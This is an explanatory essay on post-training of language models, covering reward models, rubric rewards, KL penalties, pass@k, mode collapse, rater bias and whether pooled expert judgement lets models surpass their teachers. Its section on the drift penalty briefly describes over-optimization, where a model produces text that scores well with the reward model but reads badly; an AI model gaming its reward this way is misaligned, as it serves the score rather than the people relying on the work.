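# Can reinforcement learning from pooled expert feedback take a language model beyond its pretraining data?

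## How models are trained after pretraining, and what going beyond the data means

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, and it writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. Developers first train the network on a vast collection of text, which is called pretraining. They then train it further, in a stage called post-training, on example answers, human judgements and problems whose answers a computer can check. For tasks such as drafting a legal brief, developers pool specialists' judgements into a single training signal.

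Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text that people wrote, both good and bad. Reinforcement learning, now the largest part of post-training, raises the probability of answers that score well, whether or not anyone has written them before. Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning from expert feedback can take a model. Some think it can only select from what the model learned in pretraining. Others think it produces new skills, and a third group thinks it stops working where the judges can no longer tell good answers from better ones. Comparing these positions requires knowing how the training works and what would count as going beyond the data.

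### From base model to finished model

During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, to make each actual next token in the training text more probable. The outputs of the resulting base model follow the pretraining distribution, the mix of text it learned to predict.

A base model continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook by a researcher who has post-trained several openly released models, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model named George W. Bush and then went on to an executive order, an internet gambling law and some facts about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained descendant of the same Llama model,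 named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Post-training changed how the model used a fact it already had.

*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a December lecture by Lambert (2026), divides today's pipeline into three main parts, in order: pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning (RL). Mid-training uses the best of the web text together with reasoning traces, which are worked solutions that spell out each step. These traces start to teach the model to reason at length before it answers, which is called chain of thought. Mid-training overlaps with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates complete example answers. In RL, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

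In SFT, someone has to write a good answer, and each update pushes the model towards that text token by token. In RL, the model writes the answers and people only have to score them. Each score applies to the whole response, and low scores train the model to avoid bad responses, which imitation cannot do. RL may therefore be able to reward better answers than experts could write themselves.

OpenAI set the pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the steps. Paid labelers wrote demonstrations, and the company fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Labelers also compared pairs of outputs, and the company trained a second model to predict which output they would prefer. The company then used RL to tune GPT-3 to score well with that second model. Labelers preferred the outputs of an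 InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues observed in the accompanying paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, that size alone does not make a model better at following a user's intent.

Later recipes have more rounds of training. The Chinese company DeepSeek began work on its R1 model, released in January 2025, by running RL directly on a base model, without SFT. It used the resulting model, R1-Zero, to seed reasoning behavior for the full run, which consisted of SFT on reasoning, RL, SFT on the best of the model's own samples, and RL again. In 2026 several developers, including DeepSeek, have trained a specialist model for each domain, then combined their skills by training one student model to learn from all the specialists as it produces its own answers.

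### Who the experts are

Many specialists who supply feedback work part time and through intermediaries. The startup Mercor places tens of thousands of experts in contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and social workers, and one contractor, a pediatric hospitalist, works ten hours a week for the company. Its job postings also sought private equity analysts, linguists, soccer commentators and astronomers, according to Angelo's *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’* (2026). Hourly rates ranged from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts.

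Contractors work on small tasks. A model attempts something such as a financial memo or a legal brief, and the contractor grades the attempt against a detailed list of criteria. Contractors also help write the tasks and criteria. Some of the work is only loosely related to a contractor's profession. Angelo mentions a contractor with a background in news and social-media marketing who transcribed videos and rated the quality of AI-generated ones. Recruits are not always at the top of their field, either. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, which excerpts a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, describes a writer who clicked on an offer of copywriting work starting at $45 an hour after AI had automated much of her intended career in content marketing.

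In January 2026, Mercor said it was paying experts about $2 million a day. By August it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). "Expert feedback" therefore covers a wide range of people and tasks, and what a model can learn from it depends on who did the grading and which tasks they graded.

### How judgements become a reward

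RL needs a number for every answer. Experts give their judgements as comparisons, scores against criteria or written comments, and developers convert each form into numbers differently.

With comparisons, an expert reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, usually itself a language model with an output layer that gives a single number. The standard link between the number and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a score r, and for a prompt x the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

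P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

The probability that an expert prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, while a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the experts' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log P(winner preferred to loser) summed over all the comparisons. The trained reward model can score answers that no expert has seen.

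This fit pools expert opinion because the formula has no term for who made each judgment. If 70 of 100 experts choose A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. The reward model scores A higher every time, RL pushes the language model towards A, and the 30 dissenters only narrow the gap. This helps if the dissenters made random errors, but hurts if they noticed something the majority missed. OpenAI warned in 2022 that fitting a model to the average labeler's preference may often be undesirable. The company also tested whether the fit reflected only the tastes of the particular people who supplied the data. Reward models trained on some labelers predicted the preferences of others well, and labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. Those labelers were judging ordinary customer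 requests, though, and a panel of surgeons or tax lawyers might have deeper disagreements.

Rubrics make the standard explicit. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey, define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's outputs. In an analytic rubric the grader scores several dimensions of quality separately. An atomic rubric breaks the standard into yes-or-no items. The reward is commonly a weighted sum:

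reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here each s is the score on one criterion, between 0 and 1, and each w is the weight an expert gave it. An imaginary rubric for replies to a parent whose two-month-old has a fever might give 5 points for telling the parent to seek medical care at once, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for plain language. A clear reply that tells the parent to seek care at once but doesn't ask about other symptoms earns 7 points out of 10, a reward of 0.7. Experts write the criteria and set the weights, but a language model usually grades the replies during training, since no panel of doctors could grade millions of them.

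Graders can also apply a rubric to the steps of an answer, which lets them catch a correct conclusion that rests on faulty reasoning. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that checklists of separately verifiable items work better than a single learned score, but also that it is hard to approximate complex standards of quality with a fixed rubric. Rubrics have this weakness because their writers must put into words beforehand what makes an answer good, whereas a judge comparing answers only has to recognize it.

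Written comments carry the most information but don't include a number. A banker might note that a memo buried the main risk on its fourth page. Developers can use this comment in several ways, each of which keeps part of what the banker meant. They can turn it into a new rubric criterion. They can also have a model revise the memo to address it, then use the revision as an example for SFT or as the preferred version in a comparison with the original.

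Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the general term for training with rewards based on human judgements, usually through a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead uses an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or a program passes its tests. The reward is typically 1 for passing the check and 0 for failing it.

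In RLVR, people write the problem and the check, but their opinions play no part after that. This matters for going beyond the data because a correct solution gets full credit even if no human would have thought of it. A reward model would instead score that solution by extrapolating from judgements of more familiar answers. But RLVR only works where answers are easy to check, and there is no easy check for a treatment plan or a negotiating strategy. Rubrics are an attempt to fill that gap. They fall between the two methods because a grader can mark each item almost mechanically, but the choice of items depends on expert opinion. Results from mathematics or programming therefore do not automatically carry over to work that only a specialist can judge.

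### The objective and the penalty for drifting

Lambert's chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, in the textbook's online edition, describes the training loop. The model receives a prompt and writes a completion, which the reward model scores. A frozen copy of the model, saved before RL began, calculates the probability of the same completion. The algorithm combines the score and this probability, updates the model's weights and moves to the next batch, often for thousands of batches or more.

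In symbols, the training looks for the model π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward over prompts x and the model's own answers y. In the second, π₀ is the frozen starting model and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the old one by averaging log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the new model's answers. The number β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. If training raises the probability of an answer from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the natural logarithm of that hundredfold increase is about 4.6. With β at 0.1, the penalty subtracts about 0.46 from that answer's reward.

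Developers include the penalty because a reward model only approximates quality, based on a limited number of judgements. A model that moves too far from its starting point can produce text that scores well but reads badly, a failure known as over-optimization. The penalty also ties the trained model to that starting point, since the formula's best solution is the starting model with its probabilities shifted towards high-reward text. Developers choose the strength of the penalty by setting β, and some set it to zero when the reward is an automatic check.

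Another restraint is to mix a little of the original pretraining data into the RL stage. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT after finding that tuning the model on customers' tasks alone made it worse at some academic language tests. This reduced the damage and worked better than raising the penalty.

The update itself is simple in outline. For each attempt the algorithm estimates an advantage, meaning how much better the attempt was than the model's average. It then changes the weights in proportion to

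advantage × ∇ log π(y|x)

where the second factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make that answer more probable. An attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. One consequence bears directly on the dispute. If a model fails a problem on every attempt and every failure scores zero, no attempt is better than the average, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Hence the importance of coverage, the probability that a model gives to good answers before the training starts. Rubrics soften the difficulty, since they can give partial credit to a poor attempt, and so can easier problems that lead up to the hard one.

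### How large the reinforcement learning stage has become

In 2022, OpenAI wrote that its procedure for training after pretraining used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, so it had a limited ability to teach new capabilities and could be thought of as "unlocking" what GPT-3 could already do. Lambert's figures for three later models, in graphics processor (GPU) hours, show how much the proportions have changed.

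| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | RL, GPU-hours | RL relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam, from Reflection AI (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | more than 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines (November 2026) | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | about 4 times |

The last row rests partly on an estimate, because Thinking Machines reported how long pretraining took but not how many GPUs it used. GPU-hours also somewhat overstate RL's share of compute, because much of the time goes into generating attempts (over 100 million for Beam), and GPUs do fewer calculations per hour when generating text than when training on it. The shift toward post-training is still clear. Lambert also reproduces estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI together,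 in which pretraining falls from 67% of compute at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training rises from 5% to 55%.

OpenAI's argument therefore no longer applies to the newest models, because it assumes a small amount of RL training. This does not show that RL now teaches new abilities, since a developer could use all of that training to make existing ones more dependable. The totals also cover all kinds of reward. Large RL runs now use about a million environments, which are simulated settings where a model carries out tasks, and the share of training that depends on expert opinion could be small.

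Lambert is unsure whether a "true base model", one with minimal chain-of-thought ability, still exists in public or inside the labs. Mid-training puts worked reasoning into the model before RL begins, and models that have already been through RL can supply that reasoning, as R1-Zero did for R1. Researchers who compare a model before and after RL may therefore credit the "base" with skills that came from an earlier round of RL. So a finding that RL added little to a recent base model is weaker evidence about RL in general than it appears.

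### Measuring what a model can do at all

A model that fails a problem once may still be able to solve it. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt at a problem is p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts will nearly always look incapable on a single try, but it has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. A model that "practically never" succeeds has something like a one-in-a-million chance per attempt. At that rate, it has only a 0.01% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and it would need about 700,000 tries for an even chance.

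The choice of k can reverse the ranking of two models. For example, a model that solves half the problems in a test 90% of the time and never solves the rest scores 45% at pass@1 and 50% at pass@100. A model with a 2% chance of solving each problem scores 2% at pass@1 and 87% at pass@100. The first model is far more useful to a customer, although the second can solve more of the problems given enough attempts. If RL turned a model like the second into one like the first, the developer would see an enormous improvement, but a researcher looking at large k would see a loss.

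At high values of k, a model can pass by luck. Random guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options succeeds at least once in ten tries 94% of the time. The measure also works only if someone can tell which attempts passed. This is easy for a sum but harder for a legal memo, where experts must first agree on a threshold for passing.

### Four meanings of "beyond the data"

The dispute runs together at least four bars, and a model can clear one of them without clearing the others.

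The easiest standard for going beyond the data is to beat the average of the training text. A model meets it if its usual legal memo is better than the usual legal memo in its pretraining data. Selecting among outputs the model can already produce is enough for this. A base model that writes a good memo one time in ten will meet the standard once training makes it write good memos most of the time.

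The best-contributor bar compares the model with the most skilled person whose writing or judgements went into its training. A model might pass it by combining what a cardiologist and a pharmacist each know, even if the base model could have produced the same answer in one of a hundred attempts.

A third standard is whether the trained model solves problems that its own base model practically never solves. The natural test is pass@k at high k. This standard doesn't depend on human skill. A small model that went from complete failure to success at long multiplication would meet it, even if a patient person could do just as well.

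The last meaning of going beyond the data is competence in a field that the pretraining text barely covers, such as the unwritten practice of a trade or the internal procedures of one company. The base model has little knowledge of such a field to build on, and its attempts may all be so poor that it learns very little from an expert's ranking of them.

People who think language models can only be average deny that models exceed even the average of the text. Those who think pooled judgement beats that of its contributors believe a model can surpass the best contributor. Others think reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities reliable, and deny that it lets a model solve problems the base model practically never solves. Those who think it builds new abilities say that it does, and their case also bears on fields the data covers thinly. People who think human judgement sets a ceiling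 are also concerned with the best contributor. They hold that feedback cannot dependably take a model past the point where its judges can tell a better answer from a worse one.

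## The view that language models can only be average

The most skeptical position is that a model trained on everyone's writing can only produce typical writing. Askitas (2025), in *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, compares language models to the autoregressive models familiar to economists, which predict the next value of a series from earlier values. Such a model can produce numbers that never occurred in its data, but they lie close to the regression line. Askitas argues that a language model's sentences are likewise "new, but not surprising", and that an idea nobody has yet expressed leaves no statistical trace for a model to learn.

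The view rests on three arguments. The first is that a model that imitates a crowd can do no better than the crowd. The second is that training on likelihood favors common phrases over rare good ones. The third is that raters reward familiar answers, so their feedback narrows the output further. The third argument matters most for expert feedback, because it implies that feedback meant to move a model beyond the average helps keep it there.

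### Imitating a crowd

The argument from imitation is hard to fault when stated exactly. If a model has learned the distribution of human answers to a question perfectly and writes by drawing from it, its answers are as good on average as the human ones, because it produces excellent and terrible answers in the same proportions as people do. But each answer is one a person might give, rather than a blend of several. If half of all surgeons would operate on a patient and half would wait, the model recommends an operation half the time and waiting the other half, and never a compromise that no surgeon would accept.

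Language models do tend to give answers close to the average when the answer is a number. Xie and Xie (2025), in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, asked ChatGPT to predict the 2004 incomes of 6,041 people in a long-running American survey. When the prompt gave only age, race and gender, ChatGPT made nearly the same prediction for everyone who shared those traits, and its predictions varied much less than real incomes. They varied more as the researchers added each person's occupation and then their income in five earlier years.

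Any good forecaster would do the same. The variance of incomes splits into two parts:

Var(income) = Var(average income for each description) + average of Var(income within a description)

A best guess of someone's income based only on their occupation captures the differences between occupations but not the differences within them. Suppose two equally common occupations have average incomes of $30,000 and $70,000, with a standard deviation of $15,000 within each. Incomes across both occupations have a standard deviation of $25,000, while the best guesses have a standard deviation of $20,000. A forecaster who added random scatter to match the real spread would make larger errors, so the narrower spread of the best guesses is not a sign of poor forecasting.

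The other experiment by Xie and Xie is closer to ordinary writing. They sampled 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers and had ChatGPT write new versions from the paper's subject, its title, a summary or the full abstract. The less information ChatGPT had, the more its abstracts resembled one another, and only the versions based on the full abstract approached the variety of the real ones. Much of the variety was missing because the original authors each had a different study to report, and a model given only the subject lacks that information.

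This exposes the main weakness in the argument from imitation. A model learns a different distribution for each prompt, and the prompt carries information about who is likely to be writing. In symbols,

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(writer | prompt) × P(answer | writer, prompt)

where the sum runs over types of writer. Suppose experts write 10% of the text about a disease, and half of their texts contain a certain technical term, against 2% of everyone else's. A prompt containing that term raises the share of expert text from 10% to about 74%. The model then mostly imitates the experts, whose average may be far above the public's.

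This reply works only where expertise shows in the text. Many people use a profession's vocabulary without its knowledge, and Askitas holds that models excel at style but not at substance. Even with a well-chosen prompt, imitation reaches only the average of the group the prompt evokes. RL does not have this limit, because it rewards high scores rather than resemblance. The comparison with forecasting fails here, since economists do not retrain a forecasting model on those of its own outputs that a judge liked best.

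### Typical phrases and rare ones

*Galton's Law of Mediocrity* (Keon, Karim and colleagues, 2025) argues that models trained to predict the next token favor common phrasing and suppress the unusual phrasing that makes advertising memorable. The paper borrows the idea of regression towards the mean from Francis Galton, who described in 1886 how extreme traits such as great height move back towards the average over generations.

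Their experiment used 1,045 advertising concepts from the database of 55mv, the company where most of the authors work. Six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, shortened each concept by about 35%, 70% and 95%. One concept for car sensors involved "tree people", sudden movements and a cast of children and cyclists. The heaviest cut left only a statement that the sensors detect what the driver can't see. At that stage, in 25 ads the researchers followed closely, emotional cues scored 0.28 for survival, metaphors 0.33 and slogans 0.83.

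The models then expanded the shortest versions in three steps. The rebuilt ads scored only 0.22 to 0.29 for similarity to the originals, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, although their vocabulary was more varied. Phrases such as "whisper secrets" and "endless possibilities" appeared in ads for very different products. When the prompt included three or four creative cues from the original, similarity rose to between 0.30 and 0.43.

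Most of this is weak evidence of mediocrity. An editor told to cut 95% of an advertisement should drop the metaphor and keep the product. Nobody could recover the tree people from one sentence about sensors, and a rebuilt ad with a better joke than the original would score as low as a dull one. The main experiment also didn't have copywriters work from the same sentences. The recurring phrases are better evidence, since clichés are a fault in advertising whatever the original said. But likelihood training may not be the cause, because all six models had also been through post-training.

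Likelihood training does not by itself suppress rare phrases. Its penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match real frequencies, so if one writer in a thousand would use a brilliant phrase, the ideal model gives it a probability of one in a thousand. Some of the narrowing comes later, from the sampling temperature τ, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. With τ at 0.5, three phrases with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% move to 78%, 20% and 2%. Developers often choose values below 1 because the output is more dependable and sometimes better on average.

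If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing a brilliant phrase, a customer who reads a single answer almost certainly won't see it. But during RL the model makes so many attempts that the phrase will sometimes appear, and a judge who recognizes it can make it common by rewarding it.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

Human raters may not reward a brilliant phrase, though. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters systematically favor typical text. They cite psychological findings that people like what is familiar and tend to judge easily processed text as truer and better.

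The evidence in *Verbalized Sampling* includes 6,874 pairs of answers from a dataset in which raters had marked each answer for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. Both answers in a pair had the same mark for correctness. The researchers calculated how probable each answer was under a base model and found that raters tended to give the more probable one a higher mark for helpfulness. They describe the reward as

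reward = true quality + α · log π₀(y|x)

where π₀ is the base model and α measures the pull of the familiar. Their estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which of two base models supplied the probabilities, and both were clearly above zero. Putting this reward into the RLHF objective, with its penalty β for drifting, gives the trained model

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^γ · exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

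When answers are equally good, the exponential term is the same for all of them, so the formula acts like a low temperature. For example, a base model might tell one of two equally funny jokes three times as often as the other. If α equals β, then γ is 2 and the trained model tells the more common joke nine times as often. If α is four times β, the ratio is 243 to 1.

Under the same formula, a rare answer overtakes the typical one once its advantage in true quality exceeds (α + β) times the logarithm of how many times rarer it is. For an answer 1,000 times rarer, with β at 0.1 and no rater bias (α = 0), the required advantage is about 0.7 points of reward. Raising α to 0.5 increases it to about 4.1 points. Rater bias therefore makes it much harder, but not impossible, for feedback to promote unusual work.

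The size of the bias is also uncertain. Of two equally correct answers, the one with more familiar wording may deserve a higher mark because it is easier to follow. Specialists may have a weaker preference for familiar answers in their own field, or a stronger one where their profession has strong conventions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more ratings would not remove the bias, because a reward model that fits the raters perfectly also reproduces their preference for conventional answers.

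### Where the variety is lost

Researchers call a severe loss of variety "mode collapse". *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) was an early careful study of it. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, then drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. GPT-4 judged the RLHF version's summaries to be better than the SFT version's, but the RLHF summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the SFT model reduced variety further. Initial tests on general instructions showed no meaningful difference in variety, possibly because the measures were suited to short texts.

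According to more recent work, much of the loss of diversity happens before RL. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version learned from worked reasoning written by two other models, and the Instruct version from a broader mix of sources. Both then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons between answers without a separate reward model, and finally RL. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to RL.

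| Version | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7% | 93% |

The percentages are shares of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks. RL-Zero kept nearly all of that variety but was far less reliable, solving 50% to 61% of grade-school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. The RL stage of Think and Instruct used automatic checks, and some of the DPO comparisons came from an AI judge, so these figures do not isolate the effect of human taste.

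Some of the sameness may already be present in base models. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, had base models complete metaphors on five topics. With a plain prompt, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B compared time to things as varied as a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same prompt, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. They also fine-tuned the model on a dataset containing one deliberately odd metaphor for each topic, such as time as a sandwich. The model picked up none of them, and it needed five to seven copies of the odd time metaphor to learn it, but one example of an already popular comparison was enough to make that comparison dominant.

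These results suggest that fine-tuning mostly brings out preferences already in the base model. They also support the point about prompts, since a few words in the voice of a helpful assistant narrowed the range of writing. However, the test covered only five metaphor topics, and the pretraining data of recent base models may include some assistant-style text.

Post-training data can also introduce new patterns into a model's writing. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's tendency to write stories about lighthouses and men called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Not every model collapses to a narrow range of outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that, depending on the model and dataset, outputs can be more varied than the human ones they are supposed to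 match.

### Low variety and low quality

A pharmacist who is asked the same question about a maximum dose a hundred times should give the same answer every time. Sameness is a fault only if the answer is bad or the task calls for different ones. Evidence that a model's outputs are similar therefore cannot show that they are mediocre.

The story-writing results of Karouzos and colleagues most clearly separate variety from quality. The variety of meaning in Olmo's stories fell by 63% in both the Think and Instruct versions, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero versions kept almost all of the variety but won only about half of their comparisons. The AI judge may share the raters' taste for the familiar, and beating a small base model doesn't show that a model can beat an average human writer. Still, if less variety meant lower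 quality, Think and Instruct should have won less often than the RL-Zero versions.

On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues also measured how much of the lost variety consisted of mistakes by comparing the spread among all answers with the spread among correct ones. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained among correct answers, so training had mainly removed errors. The figure was 38% on another programming set, 57% to 64% in mathematics, and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions, where the model had mostly lost variety among correct answers.

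Losing variety has drawbacks even for a reliable model. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's score on grade-school mathematics by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's answers were nearly identical. On questions that invite a popular misconception, taking the most common answer lowered every model's score. *PRISM* (2026) explains that improvement during RL also stalls when all of a model's attempts follow the same solution, because RL then has little to choose between. Its method of giving the model several distinct ways to answer preserved variety during RL on mathematics and code, so at least some of the loss is avoidable.

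### When originality is the measure of quality

Variety is harder to separate from quality in fiction, advertising and brainstorming, where an idea loses value if everyone else has it. The loss of variety is real in these fields, though researchers have sometimes overstated it. Jiang and colleagues claimed in 2025 that metaphors for time from 25 models formed only two clusters, which they took as a sign of an "Artificial Hivemind". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and 50 answers from each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, while the rest compared time to sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and many other things. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

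Schaeffer and colleagues criticize how researchers measure sameness more generally. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas passed the original study's main threshold for similarity, just because they answered the same prompt. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity. But Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison, and people asked for a metaphor about time might well say "river" too.

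Models from different companies also give similar answers. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On prompts asking for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance in meaning between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On 100 ordinary open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The researchers conclude that models are becoming less creative, but distances between models' answers don't measure how good the ideas are.

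Comparisons with people come closer to testing whether models are mediocre, but the results conflict. Patel and colleagues cite a study of 9,198 people and 215,542 model responses on a task of naming words as unrelated to one another as possible. People scored slightly higher on average. Other recent work found that models scored above the average person but below the most creative groups, and that more than 90% of the models' lists included the word "ocean". Such scores can fairly be called average, but naming unrelated words is very different from writing novels or advertising copy professionally. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also cites findings that overall creativity scores have stopped improving, and that originality depends more on the prompt than on the model.

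If the prompt matters that much, it should be possible to recover some of the lost variety. Raising the temperature adds more incoherence than novelty, according to *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026). It works better to ask for several responses, such as five jokes, together with their probabilities, which is the technique that gives *Verbalized Sampling* its name. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did, raised human ratings by 25.7% and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. The technique takes advantage of the fact that models can describe distributions they can't sample from accurately. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one more than 94% of the time, even though they could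 describe the even distribution correctly.

The claim that models can only be average is therefore too strong, but the loss of variety is real, and it matters most in creative work. Individual users may never notice it. Patel and colleagues describe an experiment in which readers judged short stories to be more creative and better written when the writers had ideas from an AI than when they worked alone. The assisted stories were also more similar to one another.

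## The view that pooled judgement can beat every contributor

A model that draws at random from a crowd's answers can do no better on average than the crowd's average member, but a majority vote can. If five doctors judge whether a patient has a disease, and each is right 70% of the time and makes mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. People who believe in pooled judgement think training can do the same for a language model, cancelling out individual mistakes and keeping each specialist's strengths, so that the model ends up better than everyone it learned from.

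The 84% is the chance that at least three of the five doctors are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

The terms are for three, four and five correct doctors, and the 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which doctors are right. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If voters on a yes-or-no question err independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, whereas a larger group does worse if each voter is right less than half the time.

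The gain from pooling depends on how independent the contributors' errors are. Suppose each doctor is right in 70% of cases, a misleading test result fools all of them in 20%, and their remaining errors are independent. A majority vote of five doctors is then right in only 79% of cases, and adding more doctors can't raise that above 80%. If the doctors shared every error, the vote would be no more accurate than a single doctor.

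| Doctors voting | Independent errors | One case in five fools everyone | Every error shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% | 70% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% | 70% |

A majority vote can also do worse than its best member. If one doctor is right 90% of the time and four others are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. Even the best weighting of their votes would only match the best doctor, because it would ignore the other four. When all four disagree with the best doctor, their agreement favors their answer by about 5 to 1, but the best doctor's record favors the opposite answer by 9 to 1. Pooling is most likely to beat the best contributor when the contributors are about equally good or know different things.

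### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

Imitation can have the effect of a vote without anyone counting votes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use that word for a model that earns a higher average reward than the best of the experts whose output it learned from. In their theory, k experts answer questions, and each is equally likely to answer any given one. With unlimited data, the model learns the average of their answers:

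P(y|x) = [f₁(y|x) + f₂(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)] / k

Here fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. If the model samples from the average of these distributions without changing it, its expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards, so it can't beat the best expert. This theorem formalizes the argument from imitation.

Lowering the sampling temperature changes the result because it makes common answers more common. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always gives the answer with the most support among the experts. Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at any sufficiently low temperature beats the best expert if and only if always choosing the most probable answer also beats the best expert.

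They also prove that this happens in two situations. In one, a single expert knows the right answers but sometimes picks at random, and the model learns to leave out the random picks. In the other, each expert knows one field and guesses in the rest, and the test covers at least two of the fields. For example, three experts might each know a different third of the questions and guess among ten possible answers to the others. Each expert is right 40% of the time. On any question, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 40% and each of the nine wrong answers just under 7%. It scores 40% at a temperature of 1, 80% at a temperature of 0.5, and almost 100% near zero. This works only if the guesses are random, because two experts who shared a wrong answer would outvote the one who knew the right answer.

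To test the theory, the researchers trained networks with 50 million parameters on chess games from lichess.org, which recorded about a billion games in ten months of 2023. Each network was trained only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. It learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time, without being given the board, the rules or any indication of the players' strength. Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish and forfeited any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

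At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. They beat their caps only at low temperatures. The network with a cap of 1500 did not beat its cap at any temperature.

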